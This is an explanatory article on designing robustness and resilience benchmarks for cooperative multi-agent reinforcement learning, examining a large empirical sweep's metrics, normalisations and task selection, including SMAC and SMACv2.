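# Designing large empirical benchmarks of robustness in multi-agent reinforcement learning

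## Cooperative multi-agent learning and the parts of a robustness benchmark

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to make larger rewards more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents into one environment. In cooperative MARL, they all receive the same reward. Researchers have used cooperative MARL in simulation to play StarCraft, model turbulent flow and control networks.

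Simulators leave out much of what goes wrong in real systems. Sensors drift, motors slip, and power grids rarely behave exactly as their models predict. A robustness benchmark is meant to show in advance how much this matters. Researchers train teams of agents, then disturb the agents' observations, actions or environment and measure how much of their performance remains. Each disturbance is called a perturbation. Robustness is performance during a perturbation, and resilience is performance after it stops, starting from the state it left behind.

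Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) warned in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a neural network, can easily disrupt the behaviour of cooperating agents. Two of those researchers later took part in a far larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which included 82,620 evaluations across robot hands, drone swarms, road traffic and power grids. It is a sweep, a study that trains and evaluates many combinations of tasks, algorithms and design choices, and it is large enough to involve nearly every decision that the designer of a robustness benchmark has to make.

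### The decision problem

One of the tasks in the sweep has 25 traffic signals on a five-by-five grid. A separate agent controls the timing of each signal. It receives only the vehicle density and waiting time at its own junction, plus messages from adjacent junctions. If the shared reward is the negative of the total time cars spend waiting across the grid, an agent gains nothing by moving its queue to the next junction.

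A single central controller could in principle run the whole grid, but the number of joint choices grows exponentially with the number of signals. Even if each signal could only hold its current phase or switch, the grid would have 2<sup>25</sup> joint choices at every step, about 33.5 million. The controller would also need reliable data from every junction at once. Researchers are therefore interested in agents that act on local information.

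The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Li and colleagues use, it has eight components:

$$(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, R, \mathcal{O}, O, \gamma)$$

- $\mathcal{N} = \{1, \dots, N\}$ is the set of agents, here the 25 signals.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state is a full description of the moment: where every car is, how fast it is moving, and which lights are green.
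- $\mathcal{A}$ is the space of joint actions. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ contains one action $a^i$ from every agent $i$.
- $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- $R$ gives the reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$, one number for the whole team.
- $\mathcal{O}$ is the space of observations, with one part $\mathcal{O}^i$ for each agent, and $O$ is the function that turns a state into the readings each agent receives.
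- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1, and sets how much later rewards count.

In the name, "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that $O$ gives the agents only part of the state, and "decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own action.

The rule by which an agent turns its observations into actions is its policy, written $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$: the probability of action $a^i$ given $\tau^i$, the agent's own record of observations and actions so far. The record matters because two different states of the traffic can produce the same readings at one junction, and what happened a minute ago may tell them apart. (In practice many policies do without it. The default network in the sweep is a plain feed-forward one, which carries no memory from one step to the next.) Training then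 looks for the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0\right]\right]$$

The expected discounted return is the team's total discounted reward in an episode, averaged over many episodes. Each episode starts from a state $s_0$ drawn from the distribution $\rho_0$, and the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the default in the sweep, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

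A perturbation can enter this model in three places. It can corrupt the readings between $O$ and the policy, change the action between the policy and $\mathcal{P}$, or alter the environment, for instance the number of cars or how hard they can brake. A perturbation's modality is the place where it enters, which is observation, action or environment. Perturbations of observations or actions also have an agent scope, since they can affect one signal or all 25. The team's clean return is the total reward it earns when there is no perturbation. Li and colleagues call clean return "cooperation" and perturbation "uncertainty".

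### Algorithms, hyperparameters and seeds

A simulator can provide the full state during training, which a real street cannot. Most cooperative methods exploit this through centralised training with decentralised execution, in which they use information from all agents while learning but produce policies that need only local information afterwards. Many of these methods train two kinds of network: an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the team can expect. The actor learns from the difference between the critic's estimate and what then happens, which indicates whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. In the traffic example, the critic can use information from the whole grid during training, but only the actors choose actions once the signals are in operation.

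Four algorithms come up again and again in this literature:

- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains actors that output one definite action each, and critics that score the joint action of the whole team. It explores by adding random noise to the actions.
- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains actors that output probabilities, with a centralised critic, and limits how far any single update can move a policy.
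- HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation) keeps that limit but updates the agents one after another, each update allowing for the ones just made. It assumes that the agents differ, so each has its own network.
- QMIX has no actor. Each agent learns a value for every action open to it, and a mixing network combines these into a value for the team, in such a way that a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's. Each agent can then simply take its own highest-valued action.

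MARLlib's *Existing Benchmarks*, a page in the documentation of a MARL software library, describes a common division of the field into independent learning (every agent learns as though it were alone), value decomposition (which includes QMIX) and methods with a centralised critic. The sweep covers only the last group. Li and colleagues chose MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO because most of their environments need continuous control, such as the exact force on a finger joint, whereas QMIX in its usual form picks from a finite list of actions. They name this narrow range of algorithms as a limitation.

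A training run depends on the algorithm and on its hyperparameters, which are choices made before training starts, such as the learning rate, the size of the networks and the discount factor. Some of these choices are easy to overlook because the software has already made them. Agents Lab's *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes how PyMARL, an earlier code library that includes QMIX, made all agents share one set of network parameters and gave users no easy way to change that. Whether agents share a network is one of the 15 hyperparameters that Li and colleagues varied. A setting is one complete assignment of values to all the hyperparameters.

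Two runs with the same algorithm, task and setting still give different results because chance affects the networks' initial weights, the actions tried while exploring and the cars' starting positions. A seed is the number that starts the random generator used for all of these. Each new seed gives another independent training run of the same setting.

### The sweep as a product of factors

A large benchmark is usually a grid, and its size is the product of the lengths of its sides. Li and colleagues give theirs as

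$$5 \text{ seeds} \times 27 \text{ evaluation conditions} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 34 \text{ settings} = 82{,}620$$

Li and colleagues describe a three-step procedure in their conference slides. They first trained all the algorithms on all 18 tasks with default hyperparameters. Then they trained again for every alternative value on their list, changing one hyperparameter each time and keeping the others at their defaults, which is known as a one-at-a-time design. Finally, they froze the trained policies and tested them.

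For example, the team of 25 traffic signals, with the default setting and the first seed, trains in an undisturbed simulator. Training produces one joint policy, which is then fixed. One evaluation measures the policy's clean return, and 13 more measure its robustness, each under a different perturbation. The last 13 measure how well the signals recover. Each starts a new episode from the traffic state that a perturbation left behind, with that perturbation switched off. One training run therefore gives 27 scores. The table extends this count to the rest of the sweep.

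| Part of the sweep | Trained policies | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one setting, one seed | 1 | 27 |
| The same with all 5 seeds | 5 | 135 |
| The same with all 34 settings | 170 | 4,590 |
| The same with all 18 tasks | 3,060 | 82,620 |

The headline figure of 82,620 counts evaluations. Li and colleagues reasonably call these "experiments", but a reader could easily take the word to mean separately trained teams. The published factors give 3,060 trained teams, and the number of training runs may be slightly lower. The listed hyperparameters include early stopping, which keeps the best version of a policy from during training instead of the last one. Li and colleagues obtained that version by saving a second copy from the same run. If early stopping is one of the 34 settings, it adds 90 policies and no training, which leaves 2,970 runs.

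The distinction matters because extra evaluations only add detail about policies that have already been trained. Suppose that with the third seed the signals happen to settle into very short green phases on the north–south streets. That flaw will affect all 27 of the policy's scores. Testing the policy under 27 more conditions would describe the flaw more fully, but only more seeds can show whether the setting tends to produce it. Doubling the evaluation conditions would raise the headline figure to 165,240 without adding any trained policies. Comparing a setting with the default on one task still means comparing five runs with five runs, however many scores each run has supplied.

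To evaluate a policy under perturbations of the environment, Li and colleagues sampled 50 episodes with different physical or traffic parameters and recorded the worst result. Some evaluations also require training, because four of the 13 perturbations come from an adversary that must learn how best to hurt the team. The full study took about 230,000 GPU hours on 4090 graphics cards, or roughly 75 hours for each of the 3,060 policies, including its 27 evaluations. Li and colleagues do not report training and testing time separately, so the computation needed for an extra seed, compared with an extra perturbation, cannot be worked out from the total.

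The study compares three algorithms, but the product 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 has no factor for them. The slides list the three algorithms and then give the same four factors. The paper also doesn't explain the figure of 34. Its table of hyperparameters lists 17 alternatives to the default that apply to every algorithm, six more for MADDPG and five more for MAPPO and HAPPO, which makes 29 settings including the default. Counting the last five twice, once for MAPPO and once for HAPPO, would give 34, but this is only a sum that happens to fit, and it would still count the shared alternatives once instead of once for each algorithm.

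If each algorithm were instead run in every setting that applies to it, there would be 24 settings for MADDPG, 23 for MAPPO and 22 for HAPPO, which does not support parameter sharing. These 69 settings per task would give 6,210 trained policies and 167,670 evaluations, about twice the headline figure. The figure of 3,060 is therefore best treated as an inference from the published factors rather than an audited count. Either way, there are five seeds for each combination of algorithm, task and setting.

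Li and colleagues draw three main claims from the sweep:

1. Under mild perturbations, teams with a higher clean return also tend to be more robust and more resilient, but this link weakens as the perturbations become more severe.
2. Robustness and resilience do not carry over from one modality to another or from one agent scope to another, so a team that withstands noise in everyone's actions may fail when a single agent's observations go wrong.
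3. Hyperparameters strongly affect both robustness and resilience, and some standard choices, such as sharing one network among all agents, can do harm, while others, such as early stopping and a faster learning rate for the critic, consistently help.

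## Scores for robustness and recovery

Besides clean return, Li and colleagues give every trained team two kinds of score. The robustness score is an average over perturbations:

$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\big[J_u(\pi)\big]$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is a distribution over perturbations, and $u$ is one draw from it, such as a particular sensor error or drone weight. $J_u(\pi)$ is the training objective $J(\pi)$ with $u$ applied for the whole episode.

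The resilience score starts counting when the perturbation stops:

$$J_{\text{res}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[V_\pi(s_u)\big]$$

The perturbation leaves the team in state $s_u$ at step $t_u$. $V_\pi(s_u)$ is the policy's expected discounted return from that state in an undisturbed environment, and the average is over both the perturbations and the states they leave behind. In the traffic example, robustness covers the waiting time while the detectors give false readings, and resilience covers the waiting time once the detectors work again but the queues remain.

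Li and colleagues write this return as a sum of rewards that starts at $t_u$ but keeps the discount $\gamma^t$. As written, a recovery that began late in an episode would count for much less than the same recovery starting at step 0. Their condition $s_0 = s_u$ suggests that the step count restarts at 0 instead, which also fits their procedure of starting a new episode.

Both scores are plain amounts of reward. Neither is adjusted for the team's clean return or for how bad a state the perturbation left behind, so the scores are hard to compare across policies, tasks or perturbations.

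### Averages, worst cases and shares

The robustness formula is an average, but for perturbations of the environment Li and colleagues report the lowest return among 50 sampled episodes. Worst-case scores have a long history in this field. The classical objective, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, write it, is

$$\max_{\pi} \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P, r_0)$$

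Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of possible environment dynamics and $r_0$ is the ordinary reward. The expression gives the policy that performs best in its own worst environment, where $J$ is an average over many episodes in that environment. The lowest score from 50 single episodes is a different quantity because it also reflects bad luck, such as an awkward starting position.

Suppose a policy's returns across the sampled environments follow a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 10. The lowest of 50 episodes will on average lie about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, at 57.5. A steadier policy with mean 70 and standard deviation 2 would get 65.5, so it has the better worst case despite its lower average. An operator could reasonably care about either measure, but the worst case also depends on the number of episodes. With 500 episodes, the 80-point policy's worst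 return would drop to about 50. If the clean return is an average, as the definition implies, the policy would show a loss even if the environment never changed. It would be fairer to compare the worst of 50 perturbed episodes with the worst of 50 clean ones.

Another difference is that the classical objective varies the dynamics but keeps the reward, $r_0$, fixed. The environment parameters that Li and colleagues vary include the penalty for drone collisions, the weight on rotation in the robot-hand tasks, and the length of a drone episode (from 10 to 20 seconds). Unless the code scores every episode with the original weights and length, which the paper doesn't mention, a team could fly in exactly the same way and still get a different return. Perturbing the physics and keeping the reward fixed would be cleaner.

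Counting failures is a compromise between scoring by the mean return and scoring by the minimum. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if its return falls below a threshold taken from the policy's own returns in validation episodes. To describe a single policy, the paper sets the threshold two standard deviations below the policy's mean return. To compare testing methods across environments, it uses a low quantile instead, because the share of episodes more than two standard deviations below the mean depends on the shape of each policy's return distribution. Both thresholds depend on the policy. Under the two-standard-deviation rule, a team with mean 100 and standard deviation 5 fails at 89, while a team with mean 50 and standard deviation 20 passes at 11. One threshold per task,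 such as the longest acceptable queue, would make more sense for ranking teams by robustness.

A similar choice arises between the return under a perturbation and the share of clean return that the team keeps:

| Policy | Clean return | Perturbed return | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 70 | 63 | 90% |

A has the higher return in both conditions, so it looks like the better team to deploy. B retains a larger share of its clean return, partly because that return was lower to begin with. In the extreme case, traffic signals that ignored their detectors and ran on a fixed timer would keep 100% of their clean return under any amount of sensor noise, even if queues were long.

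Retention works better for comparing perturbations on one policy, because the denominator stays the same. Chen and colleagues use it this way for a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At the largest levels they tested, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance when they changed gravity and 33% when they blurred the images.

Retention must also be measured from a meaningful zero. If the reward is negative waiting time, a fall from −100 to −130 gives a retention of 130%, even though performance got worse. Subtracting a floor below both returns makes them positive. If the floor is an untrained team's return of −200, the clean margin is 100 and the perturbed margin is 70, so retention is 70%. With a floor of −400, retention for the same two returns would be 90%.

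### Putting 18 tasks on one scale

The tasks in the sweep pay reward in different units, so Li and colleagues rescale returns before pooling them. For the correlations they use z-scores:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover all returns on that task, across every algorithm, setting and perturbation, including returns from untrained teams. A score of 1 therefore means a return one standard deviation above the task's average. Adding a perturbation that sharply lowers returns would increase $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ and shrink the other differences in score on that task, even if the policies stayed the same.

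For the effects of hyperparameters they use two ratios. The performance ratio puts the untrained team at 0 and the default setting at 1:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

The relative change puts the default at 0:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

It equals the performance ratio minus 1, so the two carry the same information. A 10% improvement on this scale means 10% of what training with the default setting added, which can be very different from 10% of the return. The table shows the same gain of 10 divided by three different denominators.

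| Untrained | Default | New setting | Denominator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 | +10% |
| 50 | 52 | 62 | 2 | +500% |
| 50 | 48 | 58 | −2 | −500% |

In the last row, the default team does slightly worse than an untrained one, so an improvement appears as a large loss. Averages of these percentages are also misleading. The mean of +10% and +500% is +255%, although the two settings together gained 20 points on a combined margin of 102, or about 20%.

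Small denominators are most likely under severe perturbations, where a default team may do little better than an untrained one. This matters for interpreting Li and colleagues' finding that changing a single hyperparameter can move clean return by 190%, robustness by 1,123% and resilience by 1,058%. Robustness may really be that much more sensitive to hyperparameters. But if the default and untrained returns in the denominator come from the same perturbed condition, a shrinking gap between them would produce the same pattern. Readers could tell the two explanations apart from the raw returns, but not from the percentages alone.

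Chen and colleagues avoid the shrinking denominator by fixing both ends of the scale for each task:

$$S(\bar R) = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

All methods, seeds and perturbations on a task share the same two anchors. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the anchors are −20.27 for a random policy and 3,234.3 for an expert, so 10 points always stand for about 325 units of return. The remaining weakness is that a score of 100 means different things on different tasks: an expert's return on Hopper, the official threshold for a solved task in a car-racing game, and the clean return of an ordinary learning algorithm on a humanoid robot. An average over tasks mixes these meanings, but no perturbation can shrink the gap between a task's anchors.

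Li and colleagues deal with extreme ratios by winsorisation, which caps the most extreme values instead of deleting them. They describe a 5% winsorisation that limits extreme values to within two standard deviations, but these are two different rules, which give roughly the same result only when the values follow a normal distribution. For example, if 19 of 20 tasks change by +10% and one changes by +500%, the mean change is 34.5%. Capping the top 5% of values at the next highest value lowers the mean to 10%, while capping at two standard deviations above the mean lowers it only to about 22%.

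Either rule stops one task from dominating the average, but neither corrects a wrong sign or a moderately inflated ratio. Robustness studies also have a particular reason to examine extreme values before capping them. If a setting makes the team collapse on one task in 20, that collapse may matter more than the setting's effect on the other 19.

### Clean return as a predictor of robustness

For their claim that the link between clean return and the other two scores weakens with severity, Li and colleagues give Pearson correlations of $r = 0.85$ for robustness and $r = 0.76$ for resilience. (Pearson's $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line.)

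Li and colleagues first computed how strongly clean return correlates with the other scores, then plotted the strength of that correlation against the percentage of performance lost. These figures, including the 0.85, seem to measure how well a line fits that plot, rather than the correlation between clean and perturbed return. If so, performance loss accounts for about 72% of the variation in the strength of the link with robustness, and about 58% for resilience. The positive sign is puzzling because the link weakens as losses grow, unless the plot counts losses as negative numbers.

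The appendix supports this reading. For perturbations of the environment, it reports that the line's fit of $r = 0.99$ is not significant, as expected if the line was fitted to only three points, one for each algorithm ($p \approx 0.09$). It also reports highly significant correlations of clean return itself with robustness (above 0.88) and resilience (above 0.95).

Some of this link comes from arithmetic. Write $C$ for a team's clean return and $D$ for what the perturbation takes away, so that the perturbed return is $C - D$. As the perturbation shrinks, $D$ goes to zero and the perturbed return becomes the clean return, which correlates perfectly with itself. Now suppose that across teams the loss has nothing to do with clean return. Then

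$$\text{corr}(C,\, C - D) = \frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_D^2}}$$

where $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of clean return and of loss. With $\sigma_C = 10$, the correlation is 0.98 when losses have a standard deviation of 2, 0.71 when it is 10, and 0.32 when it is 30. Harsher perturbations will usually spread the losses of different teams further apart. The correlation therefore starts near 1 and falls with severity even in a world where good teams are no tougher than bad ones.

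Resilience behaves similarly. After the perturbation stops, the policy acts in its training environment again, so its resilience is the clean return it earns from an unusual starting state. After a mild perturbation, that state is hardly unusual. This also helps explain why Li and colleagues find that robustness and resilience are correlated under mild perturbations but much less so under severe ones.

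Picking the team with the best clean return is still sensible when a perturbation lowers every team's return only slightly. Experiments are needed to show how quickly the link weakens on a given task, and whether better teams lose more or less than the formula predicts. A designer could compute the predicted curve from the sweep's standard deviations and look for departures from it. The obvious alternative is to regress the loss $D$ on clean return $C$, but $D$ is clean return minus perturbed return, so a team with a lucky clean evaluation will seem both better and more fragile. Measuring $C$ twice, on separate episodes, and using one value on each side of the regression removes this effect.

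The one clear exception in the sweep is action perturbations, where the line fits poorly ($r = 0.37$, $p = 0.19$ for robustness), mainly because MADDPG withstands perturbations of a single agent's actions unusually well. Li and colleagues attribute this to the noise that MADDPG adds to its actions throughout training. Without these outliers, $r$ rises to 0.69 for robustness and 0.91 for resilience, though removing outliers generally improves a fit. The arithmetic doesn't explain why one algorithm would lose less than the others, so the MADDPG result is probably more informative than the overall trend.

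Chen and colleagues found a related narrowing in their single-agent benchmark. Algorithms built for robustness led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels and by 5.1 at the harshest. A changing denominator cannot be the cause, because the benchmark's anchors are fixed. The narrowing does not necessarily mean that the robust algorithms' methods stop working, since the lead would also halve if both groups' scores halved.

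### Recovery and its starting point

Li and colleagues use two case studies with pairs of drones to show that a team can be robust without being resilient, and the other way round.

In one example, two drones each have their own goal, and an attacker adds small errors to what they observe. With clean observations, the drones reach their goals and stay there, even when they start from the state that the attack left behind. During the attack, they get close and then drift away. By the paper's own definitions, this policy is resilient but not robust, since it fails under noise and does well afterwards, but it is labelled "robust but non-resilient" in the heading.

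In the other case, the drones share a goal among obstacles, and the perturbation makes the obstacles larger and more numerous. The drones still reach the goal, with minor collisions. When the extra obstacles disappear and the recovery episode begins, one drone accelerates too hard, overshoots and has to turn back, and both struggle to settle at the goal. The heading is "resilient but non-robust", but the description again fits the opposite label, "robust but non-resilient". The two headings appear to be swapped, and the figure captions repeat them, so it is safer to rely on the descriptions.

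In the overshooting case, recovery episodes begin close to the goal, while ordinary episodes begin further away. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to this difference. They suggest that the policy meets situations that look like familiar ones but need a slightly different response, which they call state aliasing. This is a flaw in the policy, but it may have little to do with recovery. The drones might have overshot in the same way if they had simply been placed near the goal, with no perturbation. On other tasks, starting near the goal could make recovery look better than it is, because the team has less left to do.

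A matched control would help. The designer starts a new episode from the state that the same team reaches at step $t_u$ of a clean episode, and compares its return with the return from $s_u$. Both episodes then start equally late in the task, so the difference in return is a much closer measure of the damage done by the perturbation.

Control theory has a standard way to keep the starting point and the disturbance apart. Let $|x(t)|$ be a system's distance from its target state at time $t$, and let $\|w\|_\infty$ be the largest size that the disturbance $w$ reaches. Input-to-state stability requires a bound of the form

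$$|x(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)|,\, t) + \kappa(\|w\|_\infty)$$

The term $\beta$ grows with the initial distance and decays to zero over time, while $\kappa$ is zero without a disturbance and grows with the size of the disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes the property as separating the effect of the initial condition from that of the disturbance. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) notes that $\beta$ may dominate early on, when it measures how far the system overshoots.

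In a recovery episode, $w$ is zero, so only the $\beta$ term remains. Since $\beta$ depends on $|x(0)|$, a recovery score is hard to interpret without the starting distance. The analogy is limited because the bound applies to distance from a single target, while a benchmark measures reward, which may have no such target.

Other control theorists treat resilience as something that begins only after a failure. *Resilient Control* (2020) describes robust systems as "hard to break" and resilient ones as "easy to fix", and proves that the two optimise different objectives. In *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, Zhu and Başar (2024), whom Li and colleagues cite, model a system with a working mode $W$ and a failure mode $F$. A robust system has a low probability $\phi_{WF}$ of moving from working to failure, and a resilient one has a high probability $\phi_{FW}$ of moving back. If these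 probabilities apply at every step, the system works for a share $\phi_{FW}/(\phi_{FW} + \phi_{WF})$ of the time in the long run. A system that fails with probability 0.01 and recovers with probability 0.1 works about 91% of the time, and so does one that fails with probability 0.1 and always recovers at the next step.

The resilience score in the sweep doesn't require a failure. A team that withstood the perturbation starts its recovery episode in good shape and will probably score well, even though it had nothing to recover from. Its resilience score therefore partly reflects its robustness. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) makes the general point that the length of a recovery typically depends on the extent of the damage, and that a system without robustness will often fail beyond recovery.

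Some researchers combine robustness and recovery in a single score. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) describes a widely used measure that adds up the performance lost between the start of a disruption and recovery. A 60% loss for 5 steps and a 10% loss for 30 steps get the same score. This is useful for measuring total loss, but it doesn't show whether the system resisted the disruption well or recovered from it quickly.

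Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, keep the phases visible for longer. In their main environment two agents harvest apples from a shared tree. They divide performance in the disrupted run by performance in an undisturbed run at the same moment, and follow this ratio down to the worst point and back up again. With $t_d$ for the time before the disruption, and $\Delta t_f$ and $\Delta t_r$ for the lengths of the decline and the recovery, the score is

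$$\rho = \frac{t_d + \bar f\,\Delta t_f + \bar r\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar r$ are the average ratios in the two phases. (The paper prints integrals in place of these averages and then multiplies by the durations again, so that an unaffected team would not generally score 1. Averages seem to be the intention.) If the disruption comes at step 10, the ratio averages 0.6 over a 5-step decline and 0.8 over a 10-step recovery, and the score is 0.84. If the same disruption comes at step 85, the score is 0.96, because the quiet period counts as perfect performance. Comparisons therefore need a fixed time of disruption.

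They compute such a score for each of several indicators, including the number of apples left and how equally the agents eat, and combine the scores using the harmonic mean. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 give 0.6, where an ordinary average would give 0.75, so a team cannot easily make up for a collapse on one indicator by doing well on the others. A single team return, like the one used in the sweep, does not have this safeguard.

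Another way to allow for the starting point is to divide by the work still to do. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) defines a recovery cost as the total extra work needed to get back to acceptable performance, divided by the work that would normally have remained when the disturbance struck. If recovery takes 20 extra units of work when 100 would normally have remained, the cost is 0.2. The denominator can shrink here too. For drones that have almost arrived, the normal remaining work is close to zero, so a small overshoot would produce a very large cost.

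Starting every policy from the same set of damaged states avoids the division. Suppose policy A lets sensor noise build up a queue of 10 cars and then clears 1 car per step, while policy B lets the queue reach 40 and clears 2 per step. A recovers in 10 steps and B in 20, so A looks more resilient. But from a common queue of 20 cars, A needs 20 steps and B needs 10. Using a common set requires extra evaluations but no extra training. The designer has to choose the states, however, and some may be states that a good policy would never have reached.

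## Choosing the environments

A robustness score is usually an average over tasks, so even a carefully defined score can change with the list of tasks. The list is a sample, and it supports conclusions about other tasks only if the designer can describe the population it represents. The description should be specific enough for a reader to judge whether the chosen tasks resemble that population, such as "signal control on street grids with 20 to 50 junctions" rather than "cooperative tasks".

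In 2011 Shimon Whiteson and colleagues described an algorithm as overfitted to an environment if it does well there but poorly across a target distribution of environments. They proposed drawing one set of environments from the distribution for tuning and another for testing. Cooperative MARL developed largely without this practice. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that many used a single environment. The two most popular were the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit, and the multi-agent particle environments (MPE), simple worlds in which agents are dots that move and sometimes send messages.

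### How a choice of maps changed a ranking

SMAC has 23 battle maps but had no agreed subset for benchmarking, so researchers could run an algorithm on many maps and report only those that suited it. Gorsane and colleagues showed how much this could matter by reanalysing the SMAC creators' original data, which contained five runs of each of four algorithms on 14 maps.

Across all 14 maps, QMIX learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other three algorithms. One of the three was VDN (value decomposition networks), a simpler method that adds up the agents' values instead of combining them with a mixing network. Gorsane and colleagues then took the same training runs and kept only six maps: `corridor`, `bane_vs_bane`, `6h_vs_8z`, `2s_vs_1sc`, `5m_vs_6m` and `3s_vs_5z`. Two are easy, two medium and two hard, and both the number of maps and the spread of difficulty are typical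 of published papers. On these six, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, and a single example does not show how many of those subsets would erase QMIX's lead. Anyone with the data could repeat the analysis for every subset without further training. The share of subsets in which QMIX stays ahead would be a useful measure of how much the ranking depends on the choice of maps.

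A subset can also remove QMIX's lead without favouring VDN. If both algorithms win nearly every battle on the easy maps and almost none on the hardest, the near-zero differences on those maps shrink the average gap. SMAC became less informative in this way as algorithms improved, and by 2021 the best published win rates were at or near 100% on most of the 14 most popular maps. Saturated win rates can also hide differences in robustness. A team that always wins with one unit left scores 100%, as does a team that always wins with every unit alive, but a small perturbation would probably defeat only the first.

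### Tasks that agents can solve without looking

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found a more basic problem with SMAC. Its battles always start with the same units in the same positions, and little in them is random. If nothing were random, a fixed sequence of actions would do as well as any policy, so agents could choose their actions from the timestep alone.

The SMACv2 paper tested how well agents could play SMAC without the usual observations. It compared "open-loop" policies, which saw only the timestep and the agent's identity number, with "closed-loop" policies, which also had the usual observations. Overall the open-loop policies did much worse, but the gap varied widely between maps. With MAPPO, they matched the closed-loop policies on several maps, including `2s3z`, `3s5z` and `bane_vs_bane`. On `27m_vs_30m`, a battle between 27 and 30 marines, they were clearly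 worse but still won often. There were only four maps on which neither MAPPO nor QMIX could learn a good open-loop policy.

Ellis and colleagues also took trained QMIX teams, hid every feature of the state and observations, and tried to predict the team's estimated value from the timestep alone. The error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode and about 15% at its peak.

Robustness to sensor errors is hard to measure in environments where agents can succeed without using their observations. A team that plays back a memorised sequence of actions would appear perfectly robust because it ignores its sensors. An ordinary SMAC policy may still use its observations, even where it could manage without them, but we cannot tell from its return under noise whether it copes well with bad readings or never relied on them.

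The four maps that resisted open-loop play were `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z` and `5m_vs_6m`. Three of them are among the six maps on which QMIX lost its lead, so a researcher who preferred VDN could see the results and then defend that subset as the more valid test. A good reason for including a map is much more convincing if the researcher gives it before seeing the results.

SMACv2, the replacement, randomises each team's units and starting positions for every battle. Allies start either across the map from a mirror-image enemy or in the centre, surrounded by enemies. Units have their true sight and attack ranges from the game (with a minimum attack range of 2), whereas SMAC gave every unit type the same ranges. The open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps, including those where the ordinary algorithms won often. Hiding all features increased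 the error in value predictions, as a proportion of the average value, by at least 0.12 on every SMACv2 map tested, compared with at most 0.07 on the original maps.

Agents in a randomized environment may still each see everything they need, so randomness alone doesn't make them depend on each other's information. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. In the recommended setting, that agent's teammates never see the enemy, even at close range. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the battles when all agents could see enemies within range, but struggled when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it.

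At first this restriction made little difference, because the game also gave each agent a list of its available actions, and the list showed which enemies were within range. The restriction had a clear effect only after Ellis and colleagues removed the list and made the battles easier, with six allies against five enemies. A designer who adds noise to observations should look for similar leaks, since a policy may get the same information from a list of legal actions that has no noise added.

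### Conventions, memory and teammates

Agents that train together can also settle on a convention that lets them ignore their observations. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. Agents without memory scored 9.59 when they could see their neighbours' previous actions. "Blind" agents, which saw nothing, scored 9.23 because they had learned to act predictably.

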